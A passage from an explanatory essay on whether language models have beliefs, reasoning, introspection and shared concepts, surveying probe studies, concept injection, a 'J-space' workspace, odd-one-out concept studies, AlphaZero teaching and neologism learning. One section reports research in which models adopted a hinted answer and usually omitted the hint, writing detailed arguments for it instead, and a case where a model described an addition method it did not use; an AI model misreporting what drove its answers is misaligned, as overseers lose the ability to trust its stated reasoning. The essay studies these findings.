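*Accuracy* requires the marks to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "penguins can fly", but none of the statements contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. A probe that had learned only whether the words in a sentence belong together would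 fail in this way because it would accept both sentences about Paris.

*Coherence* requires that the marks be logically consistent and not depend on wording. If the model marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this even when nobody knows the facts. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a model's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used such constraints to search for beliefs, but their method also proved unreliable with negations. Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence is too weak to identify beliefs by itself, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might also pass the test.

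*Uniformity* requires one decoding method to work for every subject, from cities to numbers. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negated. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity.

*Use* requires that the marks affect what the model writes. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain instead of a newspaper. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, and it then recommends the newspaper, the state was functioning as a belief. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test. They altered the states that seemed to encode truth while a model judged whether statements were true, and could change its judgments. Nobody had tested this comprehensively across many tasks.

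These studies appeared between 2022 and 2024, and newer models might do better. The failures also differ in how much they count against belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement that makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. A person's brain may store what she knows about cities differently from what she knows about numbers, and no one would conclude that she lacks beliefs about either. Incoherence is stronger evidence against belief, because a system that marks both a sentence and its negation as true has not settled on either. But incoherent results may come from a flaw in the probe rather than in the model.

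The models' answers are not much steadier, since they too can change with the wording of a question. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that researchers cannot even reliably measure how confident a model is. When asked to state its confidence as a number, a model produces more text, chosen partly at random. If researchers ask the same question many times, the spread of answers depends on a setting that the user controls. Token probabilities do not measure confidence either. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give 0.5 to "Paris" and 0.4 to "The", as the start of "The capital is Paris", but neither number is its confidence that Paris is the capital.

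Some features of belief are well supported in language models. The models have internal states that carry information about a subject, guide what they write, and can be wrong, which is roughly what Chalmers's generalized attitudes require. Cappelen and Dever would ascribe belief based on behavior alone. But researchers have not found a single verdict in a model that stays the same however they put the question. Human beliefs also last, whereas a model without added memory keeps nothing a user told it after the conversation ends.

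### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

Philosophers disagree about how much reasoning requires. Paul Boghossian holds that a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. A language model without beliefs could not reason in this sense. Other philosophers require only the right kind of computation. Nicholas Shea distinguishes steps that depend on a particular content, such as writing "cat" after "curiosity killed the", from procedures that work for any content, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B".

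Networks can learn procedures that work for any content. Yiwei Wu and colleagues trained a transformer to find the value of c in short programs such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b". It relied on shortcuts at first, but later learned to follow the chain of assignments whatever the letters and numbers were. According to Millière and Buckner, researchers have found a general mechanism for syllogisms in large language models, but other parts of a model can override it when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. People's knowledge can also interfere with their reasoning. Many accept the invalid argument "All mammals breathe air; whales breathe air; so whales are mammals" because its conclusion is true. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models are biased in the same direction.

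A language model can give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact that people take for granted, rather than because it reasons badly. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test in which a bag labeled "chocolate" contains popcorn. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label would fool people. Other researchers later found that models avoided many such errors when the prompt supplied the missing fact by spelling out what the person could see through the bag.

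Many recent models write a chain of thought before answering. Jason Wei and his co-authors popularized the method in a paper whose title states that it "elicits reasoning", but LaCroix and colleagues note that Wei's team left open whether the network was really reasoning. The written steps might help to produce the answer, as long multiplication on paper does, or they might describe how the model reached it, and they could do either without the other.

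In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. They then looked at cases where a model chose the hinted answer only when given the hint, which had therefore probably changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In the rest, the models often wrote a detailed argument for the hinted answer instead. Both models now have successors, whose results may differ.

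Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that people should not describe the steps a language model writes before its answer as thinking. When a person works through a proof on paper, each step relies on the one before, so a mistake usually spoils the result. According to Millière and Buckner, Kambhampati's group found that the validity of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct. In one study, the group trained transformers to find paths through mazes by first writing out a search. Transformers trained on records of searches through unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on matching records, and sometimes better. The written steps may help only because each additional token gives the network another round of computation, whatever the token is.

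The maze experiments show that written steps can help even if their meaning is irrelevant, but they don't show that large models use written arithmetic this way. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report the best evidence that a model can use the content of its written steps. They identified internal states in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 holds intermediate results, and suppressed the strongest of these while the model solved school math problems. The suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. We would expect this if a model that has written "21" can read the number from its own text instead of holding it internally.

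There is also a mathematical reason to expect this. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take, each depending on the last, before it produces a token. Writing down intermediate results lets it go beyond that limit. Researchers can test directly whether a model uses a written step by changing it. If a model calculating (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 has written that 4 + 17 is 21, they can change the 21 to 22 and see whether the answer changes from 49 to 51. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into chains of thought and found that the effect varied greatly from task to task.

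These results are easier to reconcile if written steps matter most when a problem is too long to solve without them. A model can adopt the professor's answer without writing anything, so it need not mention the hint. On long calculations, its written steps can play the same part in reasoning as a person's do. If the procedure is also general, the model then meets Shea's standard, though not necessarily Boghossian's. But we can't assume that the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its answer, as we usually do when a person gives hers.

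### Adding 36 and 59

People make that assumption about each other too, and it is often wrong. Before comparing them with models, it helps to have a case where researchers know how the model got its answer. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes at once:

- One route estimates the size of the total and puts it at roughly 92.
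- The other works only on the last digits, and finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two results together give the right answer. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

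In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that people make similar mistakes. They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by working out a plausible cause, as an outsider might. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) compare the addition case with an experiment on "choice blindness". People chose one of two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other. Many did not notice and went on to explain why they had chosen it.

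The comparison holds only up to a point. Dehaene and Naccache note that human introspection works, but mainly for slow, step-by-step thinking. A woman who has just carried the 1 can correctly report that she did, but she can't say how she knew that 6 and 9 make 15, because the number simply came to her. The model seems to have no more insight than that into any part of the sum. People therefore usually report correctly how they added two numbers, whereas this model's report was wrong. Beckmann and Queloz consider the parallel use of very different mechanisms an important difference between language models and human thought.

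### Planting a concept

Asking a model to explain an answer is a poor test of self-knowledge if its training text already contains a plausible explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing something inside the model and checking whether its report changes to match. In a second 2025 study, Lindsey first recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted those for ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed a thought related to loudness or shouting.

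Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the injected concept in only about 20 percent of trials, even when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It made no false reports in 100 control trials in which he injected nothing. To check whether injection simply makes a model more likely to answer yes, he also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the model still answered no. In the successful trials, the model reported an injected thought before writing anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

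LaCroix and colleagues object that Lindsey defines "introspective awareness" in mentalistic terms, as a model's ability to describe some aspect of its internal state. That condition alone is also very easy to meet, since a laptop meets it by displaying its battery level. But engineers designed the laptop to do this, whereas nobody trained Claude to detect planted concepts, and the controls rule out the simplest alternative explanations.

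Later studies have replicated the result but found limits to it. Ely Hahami and colleagues also got a success rate of 20 percent with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance collapsed when they changed the prompt or asked it to pick the concept from a list. It was better at judging how strong an injection was, reaching up to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Lederman and Mahowald found in 2026 that large open models can often detect that something is wrong without being able to tell what. The models then tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", which suggests that they are doing something closer to detecting an anomaly than to observing their own thoughts.

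Gurnee and colleagues had more success with a different version of the experiment, in which the model named the planted concept in most trials. However, they wrote the beginning of the model's reply, including a claim to have detected an injected thought, so the model only had to fill in the concept. Their result is good evidence that the model can name certain internal states when asked, but it doesn't show that the model would have noticed them by itself.

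### A workspace for thoughts that could be put into words

Gurnee and colleagues looked to global workspace theory for an explanation of why a model can report some of its states but not how it adds. Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s, and Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed it into a theory of the brain. The theory holds that most of the brain's work takes place in specialized systems that run in parallel, outside awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where many of these systems can use it. People can then talk about it, keep it in mind, and reason with it. For example, a driver adjusts the steering wheel without noticing, but if someone asks which way she will turn next, the answer enters the workspace and she can say it.

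To find something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues asked which states the model is disposed to put into words. Let *h* be the list of numbers for one token in some layer. They measured how a small change in *h* affects the final layer, at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J. The scores for all the words in the vocabulary are then

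scores = softmax(W × norm(J × *h*))

where "norm" rescales a list and W is the model's usual conversion of its final list into scores for words. The averaging is important. In a text that asks about legs, a state for "spider" may make the word "eight" more likely, but over a thousand texts this effect mostly disappears, while the tendency to produce "spider" remains. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens and the states it picks out the J-space.

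The researchers chose these states for their connection with words, so their effect on what the model reports is unsurprising. More interestingly, the model also reasons with them. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it correctly answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-space while it works out the answer. When the researchers replaced the state for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. Similar replacements worked in 70 percent of trials on 50 such questions.

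The researchers also tested whether states outside the J-space could play the same role. They took the model's full representation of a concept such as "China" and split it into a part inside the J-space and a larger part outside. Swapping the inside part for that of another concept changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the outside part did so in 28 percent. When they also prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space, swapping it changed the answer in 6 percent of trials.

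The table compares the model with the workspace that the theory describes in people.

| In people | In the model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| people can report what is in the workspace | after a swap from "soccer" to "rugby", the model names rugby as the sport it was thinking of | yes |
| people can keep something in mind on purpose | told to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, it has "orange" in the J-space | yes, but its control is imperfect |
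| many systems can use the same content | swapping "France" for "China" can change the capital, language and continent it gives; such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials across sixteen kinds of question | partly |
| the workspace holds about three or four items | about 25 words at a time, but perhaps only six separate ideas | roughly |
| content enters suddenly, all or nothing | given a blend of two country names, early layers reflect the mixture, and later ones settle on one country | partly |
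| loops in the brain keep the content active | information passes through the layers once for each token | no, except through the text it writes |

Routine work mostly bypasses the J-space. When the model continues a passage with lines of about equal length, it must track how many characters it has used, but no numbers appear in the J-space. If someone asks how long a line is, numbers appear there, and the model answers 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changes this answer to 65 but doesn't affect where the model breaks its lines. This may explain the addition case, because a model may be unable to report a calculation that never enters the J-space, though nobody has yet tested this on 36 and 59.

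A similar experiment shows why the word *believe* can be hard to apply to a model. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. It then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when the researchers inserted a sentence in French. Its answers suggest that it believed the passage was French, but its writing suggests that it believed the passage was Spanish. People's reports and actions can conflict in this way too. Dehaene and Naccache mention visual illusions that distort what people report about an object's size but not how they reach for it. We don't usually conclude that such a person has no belief about the object's size. But if a model often showed this kind of conflict,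 we couldn't say what it believed without specifying the task.

These findings need independent confirmation. Anthropic studied its own models, and the lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token. *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark, but they helped to create the theory it supports. Anthropic invited their commentary for its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and Dehaene used a Claude model to help with the first draft. Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences from humans. The model has no body and no lasting memory of its own past, so they doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time.

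When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to narrate its stream of consciousness, it wrote about thoughts and feelings. When they suppressed its strongest J-space states, it still wrote fluently about its processing, but in a flat, mechanical style. Suppression had the same effect when they asked it to describe a person opening a letter from someone she had not heard from in years, and the model listed events but left out most of what she felt. Its descriptions of its own experience therefore seem to depend on states that it also uses to describe other people's. A novelist can write convincingly about a character's grief without feeling any, so vivid language is weak evidence that the model is reporting something it has found in itself. Its reports of which concept is active have better support, because researchers can plant a concept and check whether the model reports it.

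## Whether people and machines share concepts

When researchers say that a state in Claude stands for "spider", they are translating it into English. The translation fits their experiments, since replacing the "spider" state with the one for "ant" changes the number of legs in Claude's answer. But a different translation might fit just as well, and a model might also have states that no English word describes. Philosophers argued about both possibilities long before anyone could look inside a language model.

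### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language unrelated to any she knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker agrees whenever there is a rabbit and disagrees whenever there isn't. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. If "gavagai" meant one of these, the speaker would agree on exactly the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

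The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would suggest that the word means the whole animal only if she already knew which expression in the language means "is the same as". If she translates that expression as "belongs to the same animal as", the speaker's yes is also consistent with gavagai meaning "rabbit part". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still assign different references to the speakers' words. He thought there would be no fact about which manual was right.

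The philosopher Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that we should look at how words combine. Suppose a brown rabbit has one white foot. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", the speaker should agree that there is a white gavagai, since he can see a white rabbit part. If he disagrees, "rabbit" is the better translation. A defender of "rabbit part" can retranslate "white" as "part of a white animal", but the speaker also calls snow white, so the translation of "white" needs another repair. Such repairs may always be possible, but they make it hard to see how anyone could have learned the language. The linguist also knows that the speaker is human. Human infants keep track of whole objects before they can talk, and young children usually assume that a new word names a whole object.

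Nobody can assume this about a neural network, but researchers can alter its states and watch what changes, which Quine's linguist could not do with the speaker. Quine also thought that his argument applied to two neighbors who both speak English. If he was right, the argument gives no special reason to deny that machines share human concepts. The practical lesson of the argument is that researchers should test a translation in many combinations, as Evans did, before they trust a label such as "spider".

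### Whether anyone could recognize an alien scheme

Quine's linguist has too many translations. In his 1974 paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", Donald Davidson asked whether there could be a way of dividing up the world that had no translation at all. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Whatever has a scheme of concepts has a language that expresses it.
2. To recognize a creature's noises as language, we have to work out what it believes and what it means.
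3. We can do this only by assuming that most of its beliefs are true by our own standards. If it makes a certain noise only when it rains, we suppose that the noise means something about rain.
4. But that is already a translation.
5. So nothing could show us that a creature had a scheme we couldn't translate at all.

Davidson thought that smaller differences in concepts are possible, but that we cannot separate them sharply from differences in belief. Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. If a friend watches a ketch go by and admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" to mean what others call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, we'll probably decide that he uses the word differently.

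Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in 1986 by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. One of them could use Davidson's reasoning to conclude that nobody has concepts he could never understand, but he would be wrong, since ordinary adults understand Gödel's theorem and he never could. Likewise, some other thinker may have concepts that we could never understand. Davidson could reply that we would still share a great deal with such a thinker, as the nine-year-olds do with adults. His argument is therefore much stronger against a scheme that has nothing in common with ours than against single concepts that are beyond us.

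Cappelen and Dever offer two reasons why translation might fail with AI. We might see that a system sorts things intelligently but find that none of our categories sort them the same way. Or the system might have no beliefs or desires, so that Davidson's method could not be applied to it. The second reason is in tension with their argument elsewhere in the same book that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires, though they present this part as speculation about AI systems in general. The second reason is also open to Davidson's reply that a system with no beliefs has no concepts either.

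A plausible example is enough to support the first reason, and Cappelen and Dever give one in which people in a town are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and finds that one factor explains the deaths. It detects this factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which people would only need to name. But it might instead cut across "disease", "weather" and every other category people have. Even then, people would know that the system was sorting things into a kind. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a program that redesigns its own maps until they no longer contain anything like a subject and a predicate. In that case, people could not even tell what sort of content the maps had.

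For real examples, Cappelen and Dever turn to a 2023 study that used GPT-4 to describe what activates single neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to "police". GPT-4 tentatively linked another to truth, skin or sun, and it found no good description for most neurons. Cappelen and Dever admit that this doesn't establish alien content. A single neuron often helps represent several familiar things, just as the letter *s* occurs in both "skin" and "sun" without expressing a strange concept that they share.

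### Bridges to a foreign concept

Translation requires the same content on both sides, but Cappelen and Dever think a looser match could be enough. In one approach, which they call bridging, people find a human content that corresponds usefully to the machine's. The two contents might be similar, or one might be part of the other, as a description of a painting conveys some of what the painting shows. They might also serve similar functions. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, while "I am in pain" states a fact, so neither translates the other. Yet a listener who treats "ouch" as a report of pain will understand the speaker well enough to help.

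The other approach is integration, in which people adopt the machine's concept as their own. They could introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever the system detects when its red light flashes. Defining the word as "makes the red light flash" would be easy, but people would learn almost nothing from it. It would be more useful if "gloobish" came to mean the feature itself, as it does for the machine. Cappelen and Dever are unsure what that would take, since people usually acquire each other's words by deferring to speakers who know more, and it isn't clear that anyone can defer to a machine in this way.

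It would help to know how much human and machine concepts differ before trying to translate between them, and psychologists have ways of measuring that.

### Tomato, milk and wine

One method is to show someone three objects and ask which is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object affects which features people use to compare the other two. Given a tomato, milk and a table, people may pair the tomato with the milk because both are food. If wine replaces the table, they may pair the milk with the wine because both are drinks. Each answer shows which features the person used.

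From many such answers, researchers can work out a list of numbers for each object, with one number for each feature. To find how similar two objects are, they multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The probability that people will pair objects *i* and *j*, and so reject *k*, is then

P(pair *i* and *j*) = e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

where *s* is the similarity. Suppose the features are food, drink and furniture, and the lists are tomato (2, 0, 0), milk (1, 2, 0), wine (0, 2, 0) and table (0, 0, 2). With the table as the third object, tomato and milk have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs 0, so the formula gives a 79 percent chance that people reject the table. With wine instead, milk and wine have a similarity of 4, and the chance that people reject the tomato is 87 percent. Researchers don't choose the features beforehand. A program adjusts the lists until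 they predict the answers, using as few features per object as it can, and people name the features afterwards.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to machines. They collected 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects from two models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies these as ChatGPT-3.5, which accepts only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also accepts pictures. They compared the models' judgments with a similar number of human ones, which came from 12,340 people judging photographs, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

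Each model's judgments yielded 66 features, as did people's. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the human features, including "food-related", "animal-related", "circular or round", "red" and "weapon-related or danger-related". Many of the models' features were equally easy to name, and they grouped objects into clusters similar to those in the human data. The features also matched patterns of activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' representations are "not identical" to human ones but share fundamental features with them.

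People do not always agree with one another either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested another model, LLaMA3-70B, on the same kind of human data and estimated that this disagreement limits the best expected score to about 68 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The model scored below that limit. Anyone who claims that a machine "sorts like a person" should therefore report how much people differ on the same task.

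The match can also depend on how researchers question the model. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) made three estimates of the similarity a model assigns to pairs of things, one from lists of their features, one from odd-one-out choices, and one from direct ratings of the pairs. The table shows how much of the variation in people's similarities each estimate captured.

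| Task for the model | People's feature lists | People's odd-one-out choices | People's ratings of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature lists | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| odd-one-out choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| ratings of pairs | 32% | 14% | 51% |

A researcher would have found the model's concepts nearly the same as ours using only the first task, but quite unlike ours using only the last. The similarities among people's concepts stay much the same from task to task, as the paper's title suggests. The model is now old, but the same check would be useful with any new one, because a concept that changes with the form of the question is hard to match to anything.

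### What a flower smells like

Odd-one-out studies use objects that people can photograph. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covered about 4,442 English words, including abstract ones such as "justice". The researchers used existing human ratings from two surveys, one of 829 people and one of 3,500, and gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven scales measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or part of the body, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience something through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the hands, legs, mouth, head or torso.

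Xu and colleagues then compared each model's ratings with those of individual people. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not about the senses or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

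The researchers also compared how words were arranged by their closeness to one another, since "pasta" and "roses" both have a smell but "pasta" is closer to "noodles". For the two OpenAI models, the arrangement based on the senses matched people's almost as well as the one based on the other scales, and only the one based on movement matched much worse. For the two Google models, the arrangements based on the senses and on movement both matched much worse.

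These results fit the idea that models learn a great deal from text about what people find pleasant and much less about how they move. People write about a flower's beauty more often than about how the torso moves when someone picks one. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on pictures as well as text, improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on scales connected with vision. This is limited evidence for the value of pictures, because the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI hasn't published the details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, performed about as well as GPT-4.

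The study by Xu and colleagues is also limited to English words and mainly to four models from 2023 and early 2024. When asked about the senses and movement, the OpenAI models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. The answers show what the models have learned about human experience, much as a person born blind can learn how sighted people group colors. A low score means that a model lacks even this secondhand knowledge, but a high score wouldn't mean that the model had such experiences itself.

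### Why the same arrangement can hold different concepts

All these studies compare relations among things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* finds matching relations in research on children's concepts, brain recordings and smell, and takes them as a sign of deep similarity. The method is useful because it allows comparisons between systems with nothing physical in common, but it compares only relations. If a tuner sets every string of a piano one note too high, the intervals between the keys are all correct, but every key plays the wrong note. Similarly, two systems can place "horse" at the same distances from "cow" and "cart" without both connecting the word to horses. This is Harnad's dictionary problem again, and part of Quine's, since consistently replacing rabbits with rabbit stages would leave the pattern unchanged.

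Two systems can also sort the same things together for different reasons. Given a whale, a dolphin and a tuna, a biologist picks the tuna as the odd one out because it is a fish. Another system might pick it because it is the only one that people commonly eat. To tell the two apart, we need a case where those reasons lead to different choices. Given a whale, a cow and a seahorse, the biologist picks the seahorse and the other system picks the cow. Millions of random triplets will include many such cases, so the close match that Du and colleagues found rules out crude differences of this kind, but not differences that seldom affect judgments about household objects and animals.

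The problem remains despite the match with brain activity, because the microprocessor study showed how easily signals can correlate without serving the same function. A better test would be to alter one of a model's supposed features, such as "weapon-related", and see whether its sorting, its descriptions and its advice about what is safe to pack in a suitcase all change accordingly. If they did, the feature would share some of the uses of a person's concept as well as its place in the arrangement.

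### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A more direct way to find out whether people can share a machine's concept is to try to teach it to them. Lisa Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They published the work in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They looked for concepts in three stages:

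1. They compared the network's activations for lines of play it preferred with those for lines it rejected, and searched for a direction that consistently separated the two. Suppose the activations for three preferred lines are (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and those for the rejected alternatives are (2, 3), (3, 1) and (4, 2). The first number is higher for the preferred line every time and the second is not, so the first number is a candidate for a concept.
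2. They checked whether each candidate could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and trained it on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept only if this "student" then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
3. They checked whether the concept was new, by testing whether they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from the games of strong human players.

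Hewitt and colleagues note that the four grandmasters who took part had each won a world championship title, in ordinary chess, blitz chess or the women's championship. The players first solved positions that illustrated a few of the concepts, then saw the lines AlphaZero chose for those positions, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or define the concepts for them. All four players chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the final positions than on the first ones, though some improved much more than others.

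This is encouraging for what Cappelen and Dever call integration. The players seem to have learned to apply the concepts even though nobody translated them into words. But the researchers chose concepts that a weaker program could learn from a few examples, so the study provides no evidence about the ones they discarded, which may include the most alien ones.

Four players are also too few to show how well the method works in general, or whether it would help an ordinary club player. All four were taught, and no comparison group practiced for as long without the teaching. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style or to the type of puzzle, or from easier positions at the end. A player who did learn something may have found her own rule, one that leads to the same moves as AlphaZero's concept in most of the test positions, as with the tuna. A larger study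 could teach two groups different concepts and test whether each group improved mainly on the concept it was taught.

### A new word for an unchanged model

The grandmasters acquired concepts without words, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had proposed coining words for machine concepts. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google language model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

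The researchers added one new token to Gemma's vocabulary and copied its starting list of numbers from an existing word, such as "accurate". They then prepared 2,100 examples, each with a question ending in "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, followed by the kind of reply they wanted. For one word, every reply was a single sentence. Training changed only the new word's list, to make these replies more likely than Gemma's usual ones, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

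The researchers also asked Gemma what each word meant, although it had never seen a definition. For a word trained on wrong answers, it described incomplete, incoherent replies: "They're like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question." The researchers checked these explanations by putting them into the questions in place of the words. The table shows how far each version moved Gemma's replies from its usual ones toward the training replies, as a percentage of the difference between the two. A figure above 100 means that Gemma went further than the training replies.

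| Training replies | New word | Gemma's explanation | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| using "like" very often | 103% | 32% | 5% |

Gemma's usual replies averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98 percent means replies of about two sentences. The explanations worked well for most of the words, with help from a stronger model that condensed Gemma's answers to a questionnaire into one instruction. The failure with "like" shows why the check is necessary.

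Some of the synonyms made no sense to people but still worked on models. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* calls these "machine-only synonyms". In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for the new word it had learned for single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a failure until they asked the ordinary model for "a lack answer" and its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it wrote, "Okay. Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, whose typical reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. According to the paper, "lack" describes the new word better than the researchers' label, because a request for a single sentence doesn't produce the same clipped tone.

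As with Davidson's yawl, there are two possible explanations. The models may have an unusual concept of lack, or they may have the ordinary one and respond oddly to an odd request. The second explanation is simpler, because a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should leave things out. We could decide between them by checking whether the models treat "lack" as a word for brevity in other sentences, such as "her speech was a lack one".

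Some of the other synonyms probably reflect how the training began. The word for wrong answers started with the numbers for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word for short answers started with those for "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Yet asking the ordinary model for a "precise" answer shortened its replies by 48 percent of the difference. Many adjectives might do the same, so researchers should also test words picked at random. Not every word has such an effect. "Record" did not reduce the number of sentences at all, while "statement" reduced it by 86 percent of the difference.

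In nearly all these experiments, people chose the concept and the machine learned it. The exception is a word for replies to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than to its usual reply. This quality exists only in Gemini's calculations, and no human word describes it. Gemma produced such replies 28 percent of the time when given five examples and asked for more of the same, and 67 percent of the time when given the new word. People can now ask Gemma for such a reply, but the word means little more to them than "gloobish" does when it stands for whatever makes the red light flash. Like the grandmasters, they could try to learn the concept from examples, studying pairs of replies until they could tell which one Gemini would assign the higher probability.
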